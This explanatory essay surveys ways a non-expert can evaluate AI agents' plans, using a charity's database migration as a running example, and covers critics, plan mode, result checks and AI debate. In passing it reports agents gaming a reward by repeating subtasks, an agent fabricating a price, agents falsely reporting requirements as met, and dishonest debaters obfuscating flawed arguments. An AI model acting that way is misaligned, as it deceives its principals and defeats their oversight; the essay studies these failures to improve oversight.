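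Simple scores are also easy to game. In *PCTD*, Zhao, Tang and colleagues (2026) studied agents that split a phone user's request into subtasks and use each subtask to search for a suitable tool. Training that rewarded finding the right tools encouraged models to repeat subtasks, because this gave them more chances of a match.

Zhao and colleagues changed the reward to compare the tools found with the decomposition to those found with the original request. Suppose a request needs a calendar and a map, and searching with the original request finds both. A decomposition that also finds both earns no credit for coverage, and one that loses the map is penalised. They also added a second model, trained on human reference decompositions, to score coherence, faithfulness to the conversation and granularity. In their experiments, repetition fell from 5.2% to 0.7% and performance improved.

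### Recovering the answer from the subtasks

Another way to test a decomposition is to check whether its subtasks lead to the right final answer. In *STaD*, An, Kadhe and colleagues (2026) had a model break maths and date problems into subtasks and answer each one. In one problem, the subtasks are to add up the eggs a seller uses, subtract to find how many are left and multiply by the price to get $18. The model then tried each problem with the first subtask's answer filled in, then with the first two, and so on. The researchers kept a decomposition only if the model reached the known correct answer every time.

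About 89% of the school maths problems passed, compared with 59% of the hard maths problems. Coverage scores for the decompositions ranged from 87.5% to 99.3% across the three sets of problems. A problem may have failed because the model miscalculated, even if the decomposition included every step. The model also still saw the original problem, so it could make up for a missing subtask and pass anyway.

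Hiding the original question makes the test stricter, because the final answer then depends entirely on the subquestions. Madhwal, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Decomposed Prompting Does Not Fix Knowledge Gaps*, with questions such as which founding member of the European Union has the northernmost capital. The model lists the founding members, finds their capitals and picks the northernmost. It answers each subquestion separately, seeing only the earlier answers it needs.

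If the first subquestion left out the word "founding", the model could answer every subquestion correctly and still arrive at Helsinki instead of Berlin. The wrong answer would expose the omission without anyone having to judge the decomposition.

Madhwal and colleagues used the method to detect wrong answers rather than to test decompositions. They had checked all the decompositions by hand, so they took a difference between the step-by-step answer and the model's direct answer as a sign that the model lacked a fact or had made a mistake. Across nine models, this disagreement detected wrong answers better than standard measures of uncertainty. Testing a decomposition would require reliable answers to the subquestions and a trustworthy final answer to compare with.

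The charity could try this by showing someone only the promised results of the subtasks and asking which of a few donors will receive the appeal. If that person names a donor who refused mailings, the director will know that something is missing without understanding the export.

### AI critics and the errors they share

A model could also act as a critic, listing possible flaws for the principal to consider. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and had eleven AI systems review them. The best system, a version of GPT-5.5, caught 71 errors, the worst caught 30, and all eleven together caught 93.

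Litvak tested the systems alone, so the results don't show how much a system would help a human reviewer. The best system made 512 comments, about 51 per paper and seven for each planted error it caught. Some of the other comments may have been right, since the original papers already had flaws, but Litvak didn't measure false alarms. A director who received 51 comments on the migration plan would have to decide which ones mattered, and that takes some of the knowledge the critic was meant to replace.

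False alarms can be a problem even when a critic gives only a verdict. Suppose a fifth of an agent's plans are flawed, as in the opening calculation, and a model judges them with the error rates of the lenient maths judge. Out of 100 plans, it would flag about 13 flawed ones and 13 sound ones. Only about 9% of the plans it approved would be flawed, compared with 20% of all the plans, but half of its warnings would be wrong.

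Accurate verdicts helped people in the robot experiment by Chen and colleagues, but that isn't evidence that a critic would help if it was often wrong.

Using several critics wouldn't catch everything either. Seven of the 100 planted errors were missed by all eleven of Litvak's systems. If the systems' misses had been independent, all eleven would have missed a given error only about once in 6,500 cases, and together they would almost certainly have caught all 100. Some errors are harder to find than others, which is enough to make the misses overlap. Different models still found different errors, but running the same model three times found no additional ones.

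All seven errors that no system caught were omissions. In one paper, Litvak had removed the statements about preregistration and about whether the researchers had reported all their measures. No system flagged either omission. Litvak also cites AbsenceBench, a test in which models did badly at identifying what had been removed from a document even when they could compare it with the original.

Using a different model or asking the judge specifically about missing steps might help if the agent and the judge share a blind spot because of similar training. But adding more models won't help if none of them has information about a relevant fact, such as the charity's merger. The director might then mistake agreement between the agent and the judge for confirmation.

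A judge with access to the old database could look for duplicate numbers, but it might not. In the experiments by Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues, the best configuration solved 78% of the solvable tasks when it had to submit a complete plan in advance. When agents acted step by step and could inspect the situation at any time, the best solved only 40%. They could have done at least as well by reading the task, making the same complete plan and carrying it out. They changed things far more often than they checked them, and most failures came from attempting an action whose preconditions didn't hold.

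## Ways to reduce what the judge must know

The charity's director knows that some donors refused mailings, and the agent can search the old database. Together they have nearly everything they need to save the refusals, but showing the director a finished plan doesn't combine what the director knows with what the agent can find. Some methods make better use of what the principal already knows. Others let the principal judge something more familiar than a plan, such as a result, the planner's record or one disputed fact.

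### Answering questions before there is a plan

Suppose the agent starts by asking whether anyone should be left out of the appeal. The director replies that some people have asked the charity not to write to them. The agent now has a reason to look for those requests in the old database, and the director doesn't need to know that the requests are stored in their own table. If the director instead lists what the plan should contain before reading it, the director has to remember the requests without being asked.

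Kumar and colleagues tested this approach with 24 spreadsheet users, none of them beginners. Each person did one task in plan mode, where the agent asked questions and then proposed a plan, and a similar task with an agent that started work immediately. Some people built a personal budget and a schedule, while others searched large datasets for a holiday and a film.

| Measure | Plan mode | No plan |
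| --- | --- | --- |
| Different requirements stated per task | 6.5 | 6.4 |
| Follow-up details on those requirements | 2.0 | 0.7 |
| Share of requirements stated after seeing the agent's edits | 14% | 41% |
| Messages spent refining the workbook | 1.4 | 2.2 |
| Minutes per task | 10.4 | 8.8 |
| People very satisfied with the workbook | 22 of 24 | 23 of 24 |

People answered 88 of the agent's 99 questions, so they stated many requirements before the agent changed anything and had less to correct afterwards. But the tasks took longer overall, and the final workbooks didn't differ notably. Kumar and colleagues suggest the agent may have asked about things users would have raised later, or that it would have included anyway.

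The participants also knew their own budgets and holidays better than anyone else. The tasks had no equivalent of the separate table, so the study shows that questions bring out preferences earlier, but it doesn't show that they prevent serious omissions. Only ten of the 24 people changed the first plan they saw, so anything the questions had missed was likely to stay out of the plan.

This method works only if the agent thinks of the right question, and the agents in *AM-Bench* seldom asked about unclear constraints. The principal can also give a wrong answer. If the agent asks whether each donor number belongs to one person, a director who has forgotten the merger will say yes, and the agent may not check. It makes more sense for the agent to ask what the charity wants and to look up facts about the database on its own.

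An experiment by Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic-UI*, suggests how much depends on what the person answering knows. Magentic-UI is a research system from Microsoft in which people can edit an agent's plan, answer its questions and take over its web browser. The researchers had language models play the user on 162 tasks that required web searches, files or calculations:

| Who helped the GPT-4o agents | Tasks completed |
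| --- | --- |
| Nobody | 30.3% |
| A more capable model, o4-mini | 42.6% |
| GPT-4o with a human-written plan for each task | 51.9% |

Knowing a method that worked helped more than being a better model. But the simulated user gave its own answer whenever the agents produced none, which happened in 18% of tasks when it had the human-written plans, so some of the improvement may have come from those answers. The experiment supports asking someone who knows how to do the task, so it doesn't help a principal who lacks that knowledge.

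### Editing steps and assumptions

Principals can also correct a plan piece by piece. An early study, *Improving Steering and Verification in AI-Assisted Data Analysis with Interactive Task Decomposition* (Kazemitabaar, Williams and colleagues, 2024), compared an ordinary chat with two editable designs. One showed the AI's assumptions and code one step at a time, while the other showed all the assumptions, then a plan, then the code. The 18 participants were experienced Python programmers who regularly analysed data.

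The researchers chose and altered the tasks so that the AI failed every time in ten trial runs without human help. When asked for the five best-rated Nivea products, for example, it overlooked items sold under Nivea's sub-brands. Participants knew they were responsible for finding such mistakes.

Participants felt more in control with the editable designs and found the answers easier to verify. But in 31 of 108 attempts, they said they had finished while an error remained. Out of 36 attempts with each design, this happened 13 times with the chat, 10 times when all the assumptions came first and 8 times with the step-by-step design. These differences could easily be due to chance. Completion times were also similar.

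One participant did notice an omission. The task was to find popular Korean dramas with a single genre, and the AI had counted "Unknown" as a genre. The design that put all the assumptions first also displayed a summary of each column of data, and the participant saw "Unknown" there and changed the assumption. The summary came from the data, so it could include something the AI had missed.

The charity could use the same idea by having a simple program list the old database's tables directly from the database. That would be more reliable than an agent's own list of assumptions, like the one in a Waypoint plan, which can leave out whatever the agent has overlooked. The director would still have to recognise the table of refusals by its name, and if that were "SUPP_03" they would need to look inside the table or ask somebody.

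Counting what goes into and comes out of each step would catch other silent losses. In *VIDEE*, Lee, Ji and colleagues (2025) asked a coding agent running a now outdated model to analyse 2,000 news articles. In one run, the agent joined the articles and cut the text off at a million characters, which left only 500 to 700 articles. Anyone comparing the two counts could have spotted the loss without understanding the analysis.

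Editing works better when principals can keep the parts they know best. Feng, Pu and colleagues (2024) built *Cocoa*, a document editor in which a researcher and an agent share a plan. Either can carry out a step, and the researcher can run one step, look at the result and then change the rest. In a lab study, 16 researchers used it on questions from their own projects. They edited 28 of the 86 steps, added 12 and deleted four.

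The researchers found Cocoa easier to steer than a chat with a similar agent, but rated the two equally useful. They were experts on their own projects, and Feng and colleagues didn't measure how many of the agent's mistakes the researchers caught. Seven of them later used Cocoa for a week and tended to keep the strategic decisions and the writing for themselves.

The director could similarly take over the step of deciding who gets the appeal. They would need to know who had refused, and would find that the new database doesn't show this. That could reveal the gap, much as writing tests from a requirements document does. This would help only if the director did the step before the agent deleted the old records.

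### Judging results instead of plans

A principal who can't predict whether a plan will work may still be able to tell whether it has worked. The agent could carry out the migration on a copy, produce the mailing list and stop before posting anything. The director could compare the list with the one from last year's appeal. If the new list has 8,400 names, last year's had 7,900, and 200 people have become donors since then with nobody leaving, 300 extra names are unexplained. The director would look some of them up and find that they had refused mailings.

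This check needs no knowledge of databases or of the separate table, but it needs a correct earlier list. A charity sending its first appeal wouldn't have one. It could check the new list against a few donors whose wishes it knew, but would learn less about everyone else.

Principals don't always look at partial results when they can. In the spreadsheet study, only six of the 24 people ran part of a plan before the rest. Several researchers using Cocoa checked each step before continuing, partly because an early mistake would waste the work that followed.

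Results can also be hard to judge. Two of the three studies by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues used finished answers from Magentic-UI. In the last one, 12 people judged eight answers each, half of them wrong, and could search the web themselves. They judged correctly 73% of the time with the standard display and 77% with a display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions.

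The published averages imply that people accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with each display. The new display improved accuracy only because nobody using it rejected a correct answer, whereas two people did with the standard display. People who accepted a wrong answer were more confident with the new display, averaging 4.8 out of 7 compared with 3.6, possibly because it put a green tick beside any requirement the agent reported as met, even if the report was false.

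Seeing how the agent reached an answer could mislead people too. In the study before that, people often accepted wrong answers because the process seemed reasonable. They caught 39% of wrong answers when shown a flowchart of the process and 65% when shown a list of requirements and assumptions. The two displays covered different tasks, so the comparison is rough.

Another task was to calculate how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. In six of 12 attempts, the agent couldn't find the price for a child and made one up. Three people noticed, but none got the right answer. The calculated savings looked plausible. The director's comparison of mailing lists is a better test because it shows which names to investigate.

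Results are also little use if they arrive too late. A gift credited to the wrong person might go unnoticed until the charity sends annual statements, so the charity would have to keep the old database at least that long to be sure it could correct the mistake.

Some steps can't be tried out first or can't be reversed, and Magentic-UI pauses before such actions. Its developers mark each type of action as always, sometimes or never irreversible, and a language model decides the uncertain cases. For example, uploading a file always needs the user's approval and scrolling never does. A pause before posting the appeal would give the director another chance to check the list, but a request to approve 8,400 letters wouldn't show that 300 of the recipients had refused them.

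### Judging the author instead of the plan

People often accept proposals they can't assess because they trust whoever made them. The philosopher Alvin Goldman examined when this is reasonable in *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001). Goldman's question was how a novice could choose between two experts who disagree, and he considered five kinds of evidence:

- how well each expert argues and answers the other
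- whether further experts agree
- what people who assess experts say, including through qualifications
- whether either expert has an interest or bias that could affect the advice
- how often each has been right before

Goldman thought an expert's past performance might be the novice's best guide. Most people can't calculate when an eclipse will happen, but anyone can look up on the day and see whether an astronomer's prediction was right. If the astronomer keeps being right, people have good reason to trust the next prediction without understanding the calculation.

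The charity could choose an agent by its record with similar migrations. It would need some knowledge of which migrations are similar, since an agent that has done well with modern databases may still do badly with an old one that has merged donor numbers. The record would also have to include problems that came to light later. If people discover only a quarter of all data losses, two known losses in 100 migrations suggest about eight in total. Even with a reliable record, the director could only estimate how likely a flaw is, and wouldn't learn that this plan leaves out the refusals.

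Agreement between experts is useful only if they haven't copied one another. Goldman gives the example of a guru whose followers accept whatever the guru believes, so their agreement adds no evidence, even if there are a thousand of them. AI agents with similar training may come close to this. Their skill at arguing is also a poor guide for a novice, because an agent can defend a bad plan as fluently as a good one.

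Economists study a related problem in markets for *credence goods*, goods and services whose quality customers can't fully judge even after buying them. Car repairs and dental work are common examples. A driver can tell that the car runs again, but not whether it needed the new part.

For *Health Services as Credence Goods* (2020), Felix Gottschalk, Wanda Mimra and Christian Waibel sent a test patient with healthy teeth to 180 dentists in Zurich. More than a quarter of the dentists recommended treatment that the patient didn't need. Dentists with more free time were more likely to do so. Signs that the patient was well informed didn't significantly reduce unnecessary recommendations.

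If dentists' recommendations are independent, a patient whose dentist recommends needless treatment has nearly a three in four chance that a second dentist won't recommend it. The patient can notice the disagreement without knowing any dentistry. Likewise, the charity could ask two agents for separate plans. If only one plan moves a table of refusals, the director will know what to ask about. The comparison won't help if both plans omit that step.

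The comparison with dentists is limited because a dentist can earn money from unnecessary work, whereas an agent may leave out the refusals without gaining anything. Checking for conflicts of interest would therefore help more with the dentist than with the agent, although a company that charges by usage could profit from longer plans.

Customers can also rely on someone else being liable for mistakes. In a laboratory market with 936 participants, Uwe Dulleck, Rudolf Kerschbamer and Matthias Sutter (2011) found that requiring sellers to provide adequate treatment greatly improved outcomes. Letting customers verify which treatment they had received made little difference, as did letting sellers build a reputation. A contractor who agreed to pay for any data loss would have a strong reason to look for forgotten tables. An agent can't pay, but the company that sells it could offer a similar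 guarantee. But compensation wouldn't undo the harm to people who received letters they had refused.

### Ruling on one disputed step

*Debate* reduces a large question to a small one. One AI system defends an answer or plan, another attacks it, and a person decides who is right. In the version that Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018, the debaters keep breaking the disputed claim into smaller ones until the person can judge what remains. If each round halves the argument, ten rounds reduce 1,024 steps to one.

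*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from programming. The critic says that a function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The author traces the calculation, and the critic disputes a single step that uses a code library. The author cites the library's documentation, but the critic replies that the live system runs a different version, so the judge only has to look up the version number.

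In the charity's case, the critic would say that the appeal will reach people who refused it. The planner might answer that the export includes everything about each donor. The critic would then reply that no step exports the table of refusals. The director could settle this by comparing the list of tables with the list of exported files. Unlike an AI reviewer that lists every possible flaw, the critic has a reason to pick the objection it can best prove.

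But if neither system can open the old database, they may debate the plan at length without mentioning the refusals. The director's ruling also covers only the point in dispute, so it isn't evidence that the plan is otherwise complete.

### Arguments in which nobody can find the flaw

Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described a more fundamental problem in 2020. A dishonest debater can break a false argument into many plausible steps so that nobody can find the faulty one. The opponent may know the conclusion is wrong and still lose, because the rules require them to say where the error is. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that such *obfuscated arguments* arose naturally in earlier experiments.

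Suppose a debater claims that a very large number is prime, although it is the product of two large primes. Efficient tests can show that the number isn't prime without finding its factors, so both debaters know the claim is false. The dishonest debater divides the possible factors into ten ranges and says none contains a factor. The opponent would have to find a factor to choose a range that contains one, and that could take longer than anyone can wait.

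Guessing doesn't help much. If only one of ten parts is false in every round, a debater who guesses for six rounds reaches the error about once in a million debates. The judge would nearly always see a true statement and rule for the dishonest side.

A critic that finds the missing table can point to it, so this problem doesn't arise there. A five-year fundraising strategy would be more vulnerable, because it might rely on 200 reasonable forecasts about donors, prices and staff. A critic could have good grounds for thinking the total is far too optimistic without being able to say which forecasts are wrong.

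### Estimating where the flaw might be

Brown-Cohen and colleagues changed the rules so that the critic no longer has to find the flaw. One system, the *prover*, breaks a claim into smaller claims. Another, the *estimator*, estimates the probability that each is true. The prover then chooses one to examine further and labels the estimator's probability for it as too high, too low or about right. This continues until a person can judge the remaining claim.

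Say the prover makes ten claims, one of them is false, and neither system knows which. The estimator gives each a 90% chance of being true. The prover picks one and says that 90% is too low. In the last round, the prover's reward is the difference between the truth, counted as 1 or 0, and the estimate. The prover gains 0.1 if the claim is true and loses 0.9 if it is false, so the average reward is

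0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.

The prover therefore gains nothing by hiding the flaw. Earlier rounds also include a check that the estimator's new probabilities are consistent with its previous ones, which stops it from giving every claim a low probability.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that an estimator can limit a dishonest prover's average reward without doing vastly more computation than the prover, if each claim has only a few parts. The bound on the estimator's work includes a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of parts. This factor is 512 for three parts and about a billion for ten.

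An honest prover can win if it can answer every smaller question that comes up and its argument is *stable*, meaning that small doubts about the parts don't add up to a large doubt about the whole. Formally, if each part is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion must be wrong with probability at most ρε, where ρ is small.

For example, suppose the conclusion is that most studies of a drug find that it works, and two thirds of them do. Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculate that ρ is 4 in this case. If each study has a 1% chance of being overturned, the conclusion has at most a 4% chance of changing.

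Plans are often much less stable. If a plan needs all 20 of its steps, a 1% chance of error in each can give the plan up to a 20% chance of failure. When a claim is true only if all its parts are true, ρ equals the number of parts. The number of debates needed to give the systems a useful training signal then grows roughly in proportion to the number of steps, so debate is little better than challenging steps at random.

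Backups and independent checks can make a plan more stable because one mistake no longer ruins the result. If the charity keeps its old database and compares the mailing list with last year's, it can recover refusals lost during the import before it sends any unwanted letters.

The method tends to reject unstable arguments, even sound ones. That is safer than accepting false arguments, but a principal could lose a good plan because the agent can't defend it in a stable form. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest using computer-checked proofs for mathematical claims, where one wrong step matters, and keeping this kind of debate for claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence.

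The paper contains theorems but no experiments, and in July 2026 the researchers published a version that corrected an error in its main theorem. Other researchers have found some signs that debate makes judgements more accurate, but mostly when the judges were language models rather than people. The paper's guarantees concern average rewards over many questions, so they apply to training honest debaters. A director who held a single debate about the migration couldn't use them to conclude that the plan was sound.
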